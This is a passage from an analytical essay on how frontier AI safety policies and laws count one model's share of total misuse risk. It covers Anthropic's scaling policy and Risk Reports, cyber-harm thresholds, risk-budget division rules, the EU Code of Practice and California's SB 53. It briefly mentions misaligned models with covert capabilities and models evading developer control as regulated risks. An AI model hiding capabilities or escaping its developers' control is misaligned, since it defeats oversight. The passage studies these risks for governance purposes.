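Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, normally approve a Risk Report. If marginal risk analysis plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects some of the company's directors, must also explicitly approve the report. Anthropic doesn't define "major role". An analysis that plays a smaller role requires the extra disclosures but not the extra approval.

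Suppose the developer of A followed these rules and, as before, A did 3 units of good a year. The developer would have to report an absolute risk of 12 units, and A's 3 units of benefit could not justify that risk. The developer could still justify keeping A available on the grounds that A's marginal risk is 0, but only with the consent of the board and the trust.

Anthropic published its first Risk Report in February 2026 and another in August. The August *Risk Report* (2026) rests its argument about misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers didn't intend, on eight claims. These include that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. None of the eight is a comparison with a competitor's model. That seems right, because harms from misalignment mostly add up across companies, but a comparison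 would matter more for misuse.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) is an outside check on one part of the August report. The evaluators, who had access to a private version, agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its models as of 15 July were low. They also found it plausible that those models had already crossed the automated-research threshold. A company that can show a risk is low in absolute terms doesn't need a marginal argument to justify it. The policy will face a harder test when Anthropic reports a high absolute risk and wants to go ahead anyway.

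### Anthropic's case against pausing alone

Anthropic says it rewrote the policy because developers face a collective action problem, in which the risk to society depends on all of them. If one paused to improve its safeguards while others continued with weak ones, the least careful developers would set the pace of development, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation had not yet arisen, but thinks it likely enough to prepare for. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, has defended the change on the same grounds.

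Anthropic's announcement of the rewrite, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), gives three more practical reasons. The first is that Anthropic often couldn't tell whether a model had passed a threshold. Its models did well on most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available by the time the trials ended. This uncertainty made it harder to persuade other companies and governments to act.

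Anthropic also found that US politics had shifted towards competitiveness and away from regulation. Finally, a single company might be unable to provide the strictest safeguards. RAND had concluded that security against the most capable state hackers was not currently possible and would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic chose not to define its future safeguards loosely enough to be sure of meeting them, because it thought this would defeat their purpose.

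These practical reasons don't by themselves justify dropping the old promise. A company that can't build a safeguard can still keep a promise not to deploy a model without it by withholding the model. Anthropic's case therefore depends on its claim that stopping while other developers continue could leave the world less safe.

Suppose the industry causes 12 units of harm with Anthropic in it. Without Anthropic's research and example, other developers would take fewer precautions and cause 2 more units. If that were Anthropic's only influence, the total without it would be 14, so its last-in contribution would be −2 and a pause by Anthropic alone would increase harm. But if competition from Anthropic also pushes the others to build dangerous models sooner, and this accounts for 3 of the 12 units, the total without Anthropic would be 11. Its last-in contribution would then be 1, and a pause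 by Anthropic alone would reduce harm.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks the company's good influence on other developers is strong. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had drawn them to Anthropic. Once a few recruits have done this, he says, the other companies almost always take more interest in the practice. He also acknowledges that being ahead helps a company pull others more strongly towards better practices but speeds up the whole field.

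Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, thinks this is a bad trade. He argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety, and that even Anthropic's own standard of safety is "woefully inadequate". He adds that a company could set an example from second place, which Amodei partly accepts. Amodei replies that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its lead for the sake of its mission, and that its record supports the strategy. The recruiting story is reasonable evidence that competitors notice safety practices. But Anthropic's case requires that those practices reduce harm by more than the faster race increases it, and the story doesn't show this.

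### Promises, choices and evidence

Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, has complained that the new policy abandons Anthropic's unilateral commitment to slow down or stop when it can't give enough assurance about risk. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei answered Calvin's wider criticisms by listing sacrifices Anthropic had made, including supporting SB 53, a California AI safety law, and delaying its Mythos model. Mowshowitz accepts that these were sacrifices, though he thinks circumstances forced some of them.

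Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate. Anthropic (2026) says it made this explicit in version 3.1 after readers found the wording of version 3.0 unclear. The company has since used some of that freedom by delaying its development of new models by six weeks, according to Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d'IA*. It planned to keep to the slower schedule until January, or longer if it was not satisfied with its progress by then.

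The delay suggests that a company can briefly slow down alone without giving up its place. It doesn't fully answer Calvin, because competitors and governments can plan around a promise more easily than around a choice that Anthropic may reverse. But the old promise wasn't very reliable either, since Anthropic withdrew it before reaching the capability levels at which it expected keeping it to be hardest.

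The doubts that Williams and colleagues raised about judging a competitor's safeguards also apply to Appendix A. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in. Its promises to delay require "clear" or "strong" evidence about competitors, so it has no duty to wait when it is unsure. Suppose every competitor is careful, but Anthropic has only a 60% chance of finding strong evidence of this. There is then a 40% chance that it can go ahead with weaker safeguards than theirs and still keep its promise. It could instead have promised to delay unless it had strong evidence that a competitor was careless.

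Outside review provides some protection against judgements that are convenient for Anthropic. Anthropic must obtain a review when a Risk Report covers highly capable models and omits information that an outside safety researcher would need to assess the overall risk. The trust can also request a review of any report. Reviewers can publish their disagreements, as METR did, but they cannot stop a release.

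In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that the company had redacted a lot from a related METR report, partly because the details might help others to go faster. That may well be true, but the redactions make it harder for anyone else, including competitors, to confirm that Anthropic is being careful. Competitors that made conditional promises like Anthropic's would need that evidence before they had to be as careful.

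### A total that nobody has to reduce

Suppose the developers of A, B and C all adopted Anthropic's rules. Each would report an absolute risk of 12 units and a marginal risk of 0, and each board could correctly decide to keep its own model. Even though every developer had been honest, all three models would stay available, at the same net loss as before.

The reports would still be better than having each of the three companies announce only a marginal risk of 0. A government that read the reports would know that the danger was serious, but it would need the comparisons between companies to see that the three models enable the same 12 units.

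Anthropic accepts one duty concerning the industry's total risk. When it relies on marginal risk, it must describe its efforts to raise awareness and encourage regulation. But a company can report extensive advocacy while the industry's risk keeps rising, and only a duty covering all three developers would reduce that risk.

In September 2026, Amodei tried to create such a shared duty by calling for governments and companies to control the pace of AI together. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported his call for a slowdown, while President Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang disagreed with it.

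## Turning one limit for society into thresholds for each model

A government could set a *risk limit*, the largest total expected harm from AI misuse that it is willing to accept from the industry. If the limit were 10 units a year and five developers offered models, the government would still have to decide what to require of each. It could allow each developer 10 units, 2 units, or an amount that depends on what the others release, and these rules lead to very different totals.

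### From a limit on harm to a limit on capability

In 2024, companies' policies described dangerous capabilities but did not specify how much risk was too much. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposed that a regulator or company first set a limit on risk. For example, a model must not raise the yearly chance of a certain amount of criminal damage by more than some number of percentage points. The regulator or company would then work out how a capability could lead to that damage, and set the capability threshold at the level where the estimated risk, without further safeguards, exceeds the limit.

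They recommended that such limits inform decisions but not settle them, because estimates of AI risk were so unreliable. They also thought regulators had more legitimacy than companies to set the limits.

Koessler and colleagues noticed that the right size for a limit depends on how much it covers. The US government used to apply three limits of 30 in a million to a rocket launch, one each for explosive debris, toxic release and blast. It replaced them with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together, which is close to the sum of the old limits. By the same reasoning, a limit on one developer out of five should usually be lower than a limit on all five. Koessler and colleagues left open whether a company's baseline should include its competitors' models, but they warned that if companies allowed for models they expected from competitors, each might behave recklessly partly because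 it expected the others to.

### A billion-dollar benchmark for cyber harm

The most detailed attempt to carry out this plan is by Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*. They want minimum thresholds that apply to every company and that outsiders can check, so that no company gains by choosing a weaker one. For misuse, they start from expected harm. For each kind of attack j,

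$$E[H_j]=N_j\times P_j\times h_j$$

where N is the number of attempts in a year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h is the harm from a success. The harm added by AI is the difference between this figure with AI and without it, summed over all kinds of attack. The researchers then multiply the result by a number that depends on how the developer releases the model. This multiplier is 1 for a public API, an interface through which any customer can use the model.

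The paper's calculation starts from an estimate of about $500 billion a year in cyber harm without AI. The estimate comes from an earlier study that combined a British survey of businesses, an American survey of individuals, and worldwide spending on cybersecurity. The study's 90% interval runs from $100 billion to $1 trillion.

Anterola and colleagues divide the $500 billion among ten kinds of attack. For password theft by phishing, they assume 80 million attempts a year, a 10% success rate and a loss of $10,000 per successful attempt, for a total of $80 billion. They then assume that a publicly available model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, would lead to 20% more attempts, and that 12% of these extra attempts would succeed. This would add 16 million × 0.12 × $10,000, or $19.2 billion, in losses. The added losses across all ten kinds of attack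 come to $67.9 billion.

| Release condition | Multiplier | Added harm per year |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights | 2 | $135.8 billion |
| Public API | 1 | $67.9 billion |
| API with safety filters | 0.45 to 0.60 | $39.3 billion |
| API for vetted customers | 0.001 to 0.09 | $0.32 billion |
| Use inside the company only | About 0 | Under $0.01 billion |

Some multipliers are ranges because they depend on the attacker. For instance, the researchers assume that vetting keeps out nearly all amateurs but that a government's hackers can often pose as legitimate customers.

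They compare these figures with a benchmark of $1 billion, taken from state laws on catastrophic risk. The laws apply that amount to a single incident, whereas the $67.9 billion is mostly the sum of many small crimes over a year, so the researchers use the benchmark only as a rough reference. To stay under $1 billion, the developer's safeguards would have to reduce effective access to about 1.47% (1/67.9) of what a public API allows. For a $500 million benchmark, the limit would be 0.74%.

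### How much the 1.5% can bear

The inputs are the researchers' own priors, or starting guesses, as they repeatedly acknowledge. They chose the figures for the ten kinds of attack so that the harms would sum to $500 billion, and they cite no source for the release multipliers. Varying only the $500 billion figure across its range changes the 1.5% to between about 0.7% and 7%.

One of the more important guesses is the chance that AI-assisted criminals succeed in taking over a large company's network. The paper uses 60%, because Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack of this kind in 6 out of 10 attempts. Multiplying the researchers' estimates for each step of such an attack gives 8.4%. The researchers point out this sevenfold gap but don't resolve it.

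The calculation also leaves out defenders' use of AI, which might prevent many of the simpler attacks. If it prevented all the added harm from those attacks, $18.25 billion would remain. Another simplification lowers the estimate, because the phishing example has AI raise the success rate only for the extra attempts. If the original 80 million attempts also succeeded 12% of the time, phishing would add $35.2 billion instead of $19.2 billion.

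The only strong claim Anterola and colleagues make from these figures is that the added harm from a public API for such a model would exceed the $1 billion benchmark. Even with the lowest estimate of existing cyber harm, the added harm is $13.6 billion, so their guesses about AI's effect would have to be nearly 14 times too high for the claim to fail. It seems reasonable to claim no more than that. The 1.5% is better read as an example of the method than as a target for any company.

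The proposed threshold doesn't depend on the dollar figures. A model would need stronger safeguards once its success rate on AISI's 32-step simulated network attack was measurably above zero. No model had completed the attack before 2026. GPT-5.5 then did so in 2 of 10 attempts and Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. OpenAI treated GPT-5.5 as High and added safeguards, but Anthropic had no formal threshold for cyber capabilities, so Mythos Preview's stronger result triggered no requirements under its policy. A common threshold would have applied to both models.

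Like OpenAI's High threshold in biology, this threshold does not depend on what competitors have released. It determines when a developer needs stronger safeguards, but how strong they must be depends on the risk limit, and therefore on how many models share that limit.

### The same billion dollars used five times

Anterola and colleagues don't divide the $1 billion among models. They compare each model with a world without AI, so the $67.9 billion is the risk from one model on its own, and each developer can use the whole $1 billion and still meet the benchmark.

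Suppose five companies each offer a model as capable as Mythos Preview, and each reduces effective access to 1.47%. Total harm is still $1 billion if the same attackers get past all five companies' safeguards, but $5 billion if different attackers get past each one's. If the safeguards fail independently, and we treat 1.47% as the chance that a given attacker gets help from a given model, the attacker's chance of getting help from at least one model is 1 − 0.9853⁵, or 7.1%, and total harm is about $4.8 billion. To bring that back to $1 billion, each company would have to reduce access to about 0.3%.

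When safeguards are strong, models with identical capabilities can add harm almost as if they didn't overlap. A second model is redundant only for attackers who already have help from the first, and strong safeguards keep that number small. A developer with good safeguards therefore has less reason than one with poor safeguards to say that its model adds no harm because competitors' models exist.

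Whether access for vetted customers stays under the $1 billion benchmark depends on how many companies offer it. One such model would add $320 million, well under the benchmark, but four that each let in different attackers would add $1.28 billion. If a regulator split the $1 billion equally among five companies, even one model with vetted access would exceed its company's $200 million share.

A more basic problem with a $1 billion limit for society is that, if the researchers' assumptions are right, models had already exceeded it many times over before Mythos Preview existed. That would leave nothing to divide among newer models. On those assumptions, even an older model that can't complete the simulated attack adds about $49.9 billion when it is publicly available, because it helps with phishing and other simple crimes. Many such models are already on the market.

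A regulator could instead consider only the harm a new model adds. If older models stay available, a public model at the level of Mythos Preview adds $18 billion in harm ($67.9 billion minus $49.9 billion), and its developer could meet a $1 billion benchmark by reducing access to about 5.6%. If GPT-5.5 were also freely available to attackers, the added harm would be $12 billion and the permitted access about 8.3%. The requirement weakens with each dangerous model that others have already released, and total harm stays above $50 billion.

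### What each cap does to a limit of 10

Smaller numbers make the possible rules easier to compare. The limit is again 10 units a year, and five developers have one model each. The table gives the largest total that each rule permits, depending on how the models' harms combine.

| Cap on each model | Attackers use only the strongest model | Harms add | Models are complements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone risk of 10 | 10 | 50 | No ceiling |
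| Stand-alone risk of 2 | 2 | 10 | No ceiling |
| Last-in contribution of 2 | No ceiling | 10 | 10 |
| Release-order contribution of 2 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Shapley share of 2 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The cyber example uses **a stand-alone cap of 10** for each model. This holds the total to 10 when attackers use only the strongest model, but five models at the cap cause 50 when their harms add. Partial overlap gives a total in between. For example, suppose attackers would do 20 units of harm if they were sure of getting help, and each model independently helps half of them. Each model then has a stand-alone risk of 10, and the five together cause about 19.4.

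**A stand-alone cap of 2** is safe in the first two cases. Unless some models are complements, the total risk can't exceed the sum of the stand-alone risks, which is at most 10. But if the models are substitutes, the cap is stricter than necessary, because it holds the total to 2 when society was willing to accept 10. If the extra safeguards take 3 units of benefit from each model's legitimate users, users of the five models lose 15 units of benefit to prevent 8 units of harm.

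The same cap fails when models are complements, and biology may provide examples. Anterola and colleagues describe a biological attack as six stages, all of which must succeed. They note that language models mainly help with information, while specialised biological design tools help design the agent. As a simplified case, suppose someone attempts an attack once a year. It has two difficult stages, each with a 10% chance of success, and would do 100 units of harm if both succeeded. Without AI, the expected harm is 1 unit a year. One model raises the first stage's chance of success to 30%, and another does the same for the second stage. Either model alone raises the expected harm to 3 units, so each has a stand-alone risk of 2 and meets the cap. Together, they raise the attack's chance of success to 9% and add 8 units of expected harm. If the other three developers' models add 2 units each,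 the total added is 14 units, even though all five developers have complied.

The researchers could not give a numerical threshold for biology. Too few sophisticated biological attacks have occurred in modern times to estimate any of the three factors from experience, and no existing test covers every stage and meets their other standards. They think experts will have to estimate how much AI helps at each stage. Those estimates would need to cover combinations of models as well as single ones, or they would miss cases like this.

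**A cap on added risk** does not reliably limit total risk. If five equally capable models each have a stand-alone risk of 1,000 and attackers need only one, each model's last-in contribution (the risk it adds when the others are already available) is 0, so all five meet the cap. The cap does limit total risk when models are complements, because their last-in contributions sum to at least the total. Release-order contributions, which measure the risk each model adds to those released before it, always sum to the total. A cap of 2 on these contributions therefore limits the total to 10 if five developers each release only one model. After fifty releases, the total could reach 100, and some company policies already allow this kind of gradual increase.

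**Capping each model's Shapley share at 2** keeps the total at or below 10 for any kind of overlap, because the five shares sum to the total. But a developer can't control its own share. Suppose the five models are perfect substitutes, each with a stand-alone risk of 10 and so a share of 2. If one developer withdraws its model, the other four shares rise to 2.5, and those four developers exceed the cap even though the total is still 10 and they haven't changed anything.

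The cap can also block models when the total risk is acceptable. Suppose attackers use the strongest model and the five stand-alone risks are 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10. The total is then 10, and the shares are 0.4, 0.9, 1.57, 2.57 and 4.57, so the two strongest models exceed the cap. A regulator could let their developers buy the other three models' unused allowance, which would just cover the excess. But the prices would have to change whenever a release or a new safeguard changed the shares.

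The cap also has to depend on the number of developers. If five more enter the market and the cap stays at 2, ten perfect substitutes could each have a stand-alone risk of 20, which would also be the market's total risk. To keep the total at 10, the regulator has to lower the cap to 1. Ten substitutes that each have a stand-alone risk of 10 would already meet the new cap, since the newcomers' entry reduces each share to 1. But if harms add, each of the original five developers must cut its risk from 2 units to 1 to make room for the newcomers. Established companies would then have a strong reason to oppose new competitors, and they could not cut the risk of any open-weight models they had already released.

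Instead of dividing the limit, a regulator could permit a release only if the expected harm from all available models, including the new one, stayed at or below 10 units. This rule would allow an exact substitute for an existing model but block a model that was dangerous only in combination with others. The regulator would have to estimate the harm from the whole market, but a Shapley cap requires that estimate and many others. The main objection is that the rule favours whoever arrives first. If harms add and the first developer uses all 10 units, the other four can release nothing, so every developer has a reason to hurry. The rule also doesn't specify who should cut back if the total is already above the limit.

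### How aviation divides a limit

Aviation regulators have divided a limit on catastrophic accidents for decades, and their method is the equivalent of the stand-alone cap of 2. According to *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, the method began with British officials certifying Concorde in the 1960s. They put the chance of a severe accident at about one in a million per flight hour and guessed that 10% of such accidents resulted from the design of the aircraft's systems. They therefore set the limit for system failures at one in ten million per flight hour.

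The officials found it impractical to analyse every hazard and prove that the combined probability stayed below this limit. Instead, they assumed that an aircraft had no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions, meaning system failures that would normally destroy it. They divided the limit equally among these conditions, which allowed each a probability of one in a billion per flight hour. The FAA adopted the approach in 1982 and still uses the same number.

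The division works for aircraft partly because a manufacturer submits the whole aircraft to one authority. If two of its systems are dangerous together, the same engineers and officials can see both. An AI developer submits at most its own models, and it may know little about a competitor's safeguards.

Aviation engineers can also list most of the contributors to the total risk before an aircraft carries passengers. If a design had 130 catastrophic failure conditions, each with a probability of one in a billion, officials could see that the total was 30% over the limit and ask for changes. But the number of AI models keeps growing after a regulator has set its cap, and nobody can redesign the market as a whole.

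Finally, dividing the limit is safe because the chance that at least one of a hundred failures happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances. Any overlap makes the true risk lower than that sum. Complements would be a problem, but aviation deals with them by analysing combinations of failures. The rules forbid any design in which a single failure leads to catastrophe, so a catastrophic condition normally requires several failures at once, and engineers estimate the probability of that combination. The FAA tells them to check whether the failures are independent, because one fire or maintenance mistake might cause them all. The AI equivalent would be to estimate the harm from the flaw-finding and message-writing models together and count it against the limit as a separate item.

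Two other differences make the comparison less encouraging for AI. Aviation's limit applies to each flight hour, so the permitted number of accidents doubles if airlines fly twice as much, but a misuse limit of 10 units a year doesn't grow when more people use the models. Aviation regulators also don't rely on the number alone. The FAA says that its figures are not goals for the accident rate, and that a calculated probability of one in a billion isn't enough if experience indicates that the failure can happen. Its confidence comes from decades of safe flights with aircraft designed this way, and Anterola and colleagues' benchmark has no such record.

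### Proposals for a risk budget

Several recent proposals treat a risk limit as a budget, though they mostly divide it within one company or system. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) suggests that a developer could set the total risk it will accept and then divide that amount among different capabilities. A company that wants to improve its model's programming might allocate more of the budget to cyber misuse and less to other dangers. This is a sensible way to keep one company's choices consistent, but if five companies each set their own budget, the total risk is whatever the five budgets together allow.

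Banerjee and Raju give each part of a single AI system its own maximum risk, and the maximums sum to the system's budget. They intend the developer to keep updating its estimate of how much of the budget each part is using. The same method could in principle cover several developers, with one maximum for each. But like the stand-alone cap of 2, simple addition would be too strict for substitutes and unsafe for complements.

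*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) comes closer to managing risk across an industry. Mehta bases the proposal on banking regulation since the 2008 financial crisis, which tries to prevent risks from building up across many banks even when each looks sound alone. AI companies would report to a government coordinator, and safety requirements would become stricter for everyone when the industry's capabilities are advancing unusually fast. These requirements could include more outside testing, tighter limits on the tools a model can use, and slower deployment. Companies whose failure would do the most damage would face the strictest rules. The plan covers only models that companies use internally, but it could later extend to public releases.

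This would respond to the combined effect of many small advances, which a cap on each release does not. But the main signal measures how fast capabilities are rising, not how much harm is possible. If the total climbed to 30 units and then stopped, the signal would fall and the extra requirements would relax, even though the total was three times a limit of 10. Misuse would still be dangerous during that calm period, though Mehta may be right that rules that relax in calm periods are more likely to survive changes of government.

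The measure of each model's risk has a similar weakness. Mehta multiplies the computing power used to train a model by its autonomy and its reach, with the last two scored relative to the industry's leaders. If the most widely used model doubles its reach, every other model's reach score halves, and so does its measured risk, although none has become safer. A fixed scale would avoid this. Mehta regards the moving scale as an advantage because it adjusts as the industry changes.

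The coordinator may be the most useful part of the plan. It would look for warning signs such as a single trick that defeats the safeguards of two or more companies. Five companies that each cut access to 1.47% might together permit $1 billion of harm if the same attackers get past all of them, or nearly $5 billion if mostly different attackers get past each one. No single company can tell which case applies, but a coordinator that received reports from all five might.

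## What the EU Code of Practice and US state laws count as a model's contribution

The EU's Code of Practice for AI models and the AI laws of California and New York place duties on each developer rather than limiting the total harm from all models together. A developer that wants lighter duties may therefore argue that its model adds little risk beyond that of models already available. The two state laws leave almost no room for that argument. The Code allows a version of it for protection against theft, but it is unclear whether the Code also allows it for misuse.

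### Acceptable risk under the EU Code

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", meaning large-scale risk specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. The safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives these companies one way to meet those duties. Signing the Code is voluntary, and the Commission says the chapter concerns only a few providers.

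A company that has signed the Code may put a model on the market only if it determines that the "systemic risks stemming from the model" are acceptable. The Code gives no figure for acceptable risk. Each company sets its own risk tiers and must explain why they keep the risk acceptable with a margin of safety. For chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, large cyberattacks, loss of control, and harmful manipulation, the company must define the tiers by what the model can do.

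A tier of this kind works like a limit on stand-alone risk. If model A is already on the market and model B gives attackers the same help, B reaches the same tier as it would if A did not exist. But the Code doesn't expressly forbid B's developer from taking A into account, and some of its wording could support an attempt to do so:

- The weapons danger includes "significantly lowering the barriers to entry" for attackers, but the Code doesn't specify a baseline. B's developer could argue that A has already lowered the barriers.
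- Safeguards have to be "appropriate", which the Code defines as suitable and necessary for their purpose. B's developer could argue that a safeguard that prevents no harm isn't necessary.
- Companies must gather background information on each risk, and one suggested method is to analyse the capabilities of other models on the market. They must take what they find into account when deciding whether a risk is acceptable.

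Williams and colleagues think the Code seems to let companies compare their models with open models for security, but is less clear about whether they may compare them with competitors' models when assessing misuse.

The stand-alone reading seems stronger. The drafters wrote an explicit exemption for security, based on comparison with open models, but nothing similar for safeguards against misuse. They also asked companies to interpret the Code in light of its purpose, which is to assess and reduce systemic risk. OpenAI may have read the Code this way too, since its Frontier Governance Framework leaves out the clause on competitors, but it could have had other reasons. The Commission's AI Office, which oversees these models, could settle the question, because companies must interpret the Code in line with any guidance it issues.

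The Code is clearer about models that complement each other, because it lists interactions with other AI models as a potential source of systemic risk. The developer of the flaw-finding model in the hospital attack therefore should not assess it in isolation. The Code also generally counts all the versions of a model that together make up the risk as one model, so a company can't lower its assessed risk by splitting a model into versions.

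However, a company has to judge only the risks from its own model. The Code also requires the "overall systemic risk" to be acceptable, but this appears to mean the total of all risks from that model, not from all models on the market. Five companies could each keep their risk acceptable while their combined risk exceeds a limit for society.

### Models "similarly safe" to an earlier one

The Code reduces some requirements for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier model, called a safe reference model. A model can serve as a reference if it was on the market before the Commission published the chapter in July 2025. A newer model qualifies if its developer has completed the full assessment, found the risks acceptable and sent a report to the AI Office. In either case, there must be no other good reason to think the reference model's risks are unacceptable.

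The company making the comparison must also know enough about the reference model. The Code assumes that a company knows enough about its own models, but assumes this for a competitor's model only if the company has all the information needed for a full assessment, including the weights. Companies will therefore find it much easier to use their own earlier models as references than a competitor's closed model.

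The new model then has to meet three conditions:

1. The company doesn't foresee a materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
2. The new model scores no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences or minor gains that don't materially increase the risk.
3. There is no known difference between the models, and no other good reason, to expect a material increase in risk.

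This procedure compares two models without subtracting one model's risk from the other's. If A's risk of 2 units is acceptable, B's risk of 2 units is acceptable for the same reason, even if the harms add up to 4. If A enables 12 units and its developer has never shown that this is acceptable, B's developer generally can't use A as a reference. The main weakness is that a model from before July 2025 can qualify as a reference even if nobody has shown that its risks were acceptable.

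The relief also covers only some of the developer's duties. The developer of a similarly safe model doesn't have to arrange independent evaluations, give outside evaluators free access after release, or publish a summary of its report. It can also skip the report's six-monthly updates if the model is similarly safe for every danger the developer has identified. It still has to assess the model itself, decide whether the risks are acceptable, apply safeguards, and justify the comparison to the AI Office. If the reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped.

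Small increases might still accumulate. If each similarly safe model could serve as the reference for the next, ten releases that each raised the risk by 3% would take it from 5 units to 6.7. A strict reading of the Code probably prevents this, because a new reference model must have completed the full assessment, and a model that skipped outside evaluation has not. However, the Code doesn't state this explicitly.

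Similarity can also increase a company's duties. Under the Code, a developer may have to update its report after, for example, a serious incident or near miss involving a similar model. If attackers used A to make a weapon, B's developer would have to reconsider its case for releasing B.

### The exemption for models weaker than an open one

Under Commitment 6, companies must protect their models against theft and unauthorised access. A model is exempt if its capabilities are "inferior" to those of at least one open-weight model. The exemption follows the same last-in reasoning as Google DeepMind's policy on security.

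The Code exempts model B from full protection only if B is less capable than an open model, A. If the two are equally capable, B still needs full protection, even though stealing it would add nothing. Requiring B to be less capable leaves a small margin for error in the comparison.

The exemption is otherwise broad. It removes the whole commitment instead of lowering the level of protection, and it applies however dangerous the open model is. A reckless open release can therefore exempt every weaker closed model from the Code's security requirements, even though it can't serve as a safe reference model.

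The Code also doesn't specify which capabilities matter. Suppose an open model enables 6 units of biological harm. A closed model is worse at most tasks but better at biology, and enables 8. Stealing the closed model would give attackers the means to do 2 more units of harm. The closed model would be exempt if "capabilities" means overall ability, but not if it means ability in each dangerous area. Comparing ability in each dangerous area fits the Code's purpose better.

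Many closed models could eventually qualify for the exemption. If open models stay as close behind closed ones as AISI estimated for cybersecurity, a closed model could lose the Code's protection against theft within about a year of its release. This assumes that its developer may claim the exemption as soon as a better open model appears.

### When the frontier moves on

The AI Act's definition of systemic risk also depends on other models. It covers risks specific to capabilities that "match or exceed" those of the most advanced general-purpose models. A developer is therefore not exempt just because another developer released an equally capable model first, though it might be if more advanced models are already available when it releases its own.

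The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, but companies can contest this. Suppose the most advanced models enable 12 units of harm this year and 20 next year. A company that releases a 12-unit model next year could argue that its model is no longer among the most advanced.

The experts who led the chapter's drafting want the Commission to go further in this direction. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they say they assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have these duties. They warn that the computing threshold may soon cover hundreds of models, and ask the Commission to state that the duties apply only to risks specific to the frontier of capabilities.

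This would let a small office concentrate on the most capable models. It would also be reasonable if attackers always had access to the strongest model, since a 12-unit model adds nothing once a 20-unit model is freely available. But if the leading companies have strong safeguards, attackers will look for the best model without strong safeguards. That model may have fallen behind the frontier, so that its developer no longer has duties for it under the Act.

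### California's definition of catastrophic risk

California's *Senate Bill No. 53*, which became law in September 2025, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. It places its main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

The law defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on a model, or its storage, use or deployment of the model, "will materially contribute" to one of two outcomes. One is death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The other is more than $1 billion in damage to property or loss of it. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

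- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The second item leaves out much ordinary misuse. If criminals directed every step of the hospital attack, the second item wouldn't cover it, no matter how much the models had helped.

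The law doesn't define "materially contribute". In ordinary language, the phrase refers to what a model did in an incident, not what would have happened without it. If an attacker used B to make a weapon, B contributed materially to the harm even if A would have worked just as well. Under Meta's test of whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, B would not qualify, because the attacker could have used A. Some of the tests courts use for causation also depend on what would have happened otherwise.

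On this reading, the law counts the harm from incidents in which a model plays a material part, which doesn't match any of the four rules for dividing harm. Suppose attackers do 12 units of harm with models A, B and C. If they use the three equally, each model is involved in 4 units, which happens to equal its Shapley share. If 80% choose A and the rest split evenly between B and C, A is involved in 9.6 units and the others in 1.2 each. When an attack requires two models, both are involved in all of its harm, so the figures can add up to more than the total.

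A developer in a crowded market might still claim that its model's share of the risk is too small to be "material". If the yearly chance of a mass-casualty attack were 1.2% and attackers were equally likely to use any of twelve models, each model would have a 0.1% chance of being used in an attack that year. The law gives no figure for "material", but a regulator could reasonably apply the term to a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of more than 50 deaths.

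### Information available elsewhere

California excludes some risks from the definition. The most relevant exclusion covers information that a model outputs if it is publicly accessible in a substantially similar form "from a source other than a foundation model". The legislature added an exemption for public information by amendment, according to its bill analysis. The final text limits the exclusion to sources other than foundation models, so B's developer cannot claim it by showing that A outputs similar information.

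The law defines a foundation model as one trained on a broad data set, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. It sets no minimum size or computing power, so the definition includes old models, small models and open-weight models such as gpt-oss. The law therefore sets something close to a pre-AI baseline. A developer can cite a textbook or a website as an existing source of information, but not another company's chatbot.

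But the baseline can change over time, unlike OpenAI's baseline for biology, which is fixed at 2021. If someone used A to write a weapons manual and posted it on a website, B's developer could argue that the website was a source other than a foundation model. More such material would gradually raise the baseline. Specialised biological design tools might also count as other sources, since they aren't designed for general output.

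The exclusion is also limited to information. It doesn't cover a model that carries out a cyberattack by itself, even if instructions for such attacks are online. It probably doesn't cover a model that corrects a novice's mistakes either, since a textbook doesn't provide that help in a substantially similar form.

Another exclusion covers harm that a model causes in combination with other software, but only if the model did not materially contribute. If a weapon required one model to plan the work and another to design the agent, neither developer could rely on this exclusion by blaming the other's model.

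### New York and Illinois

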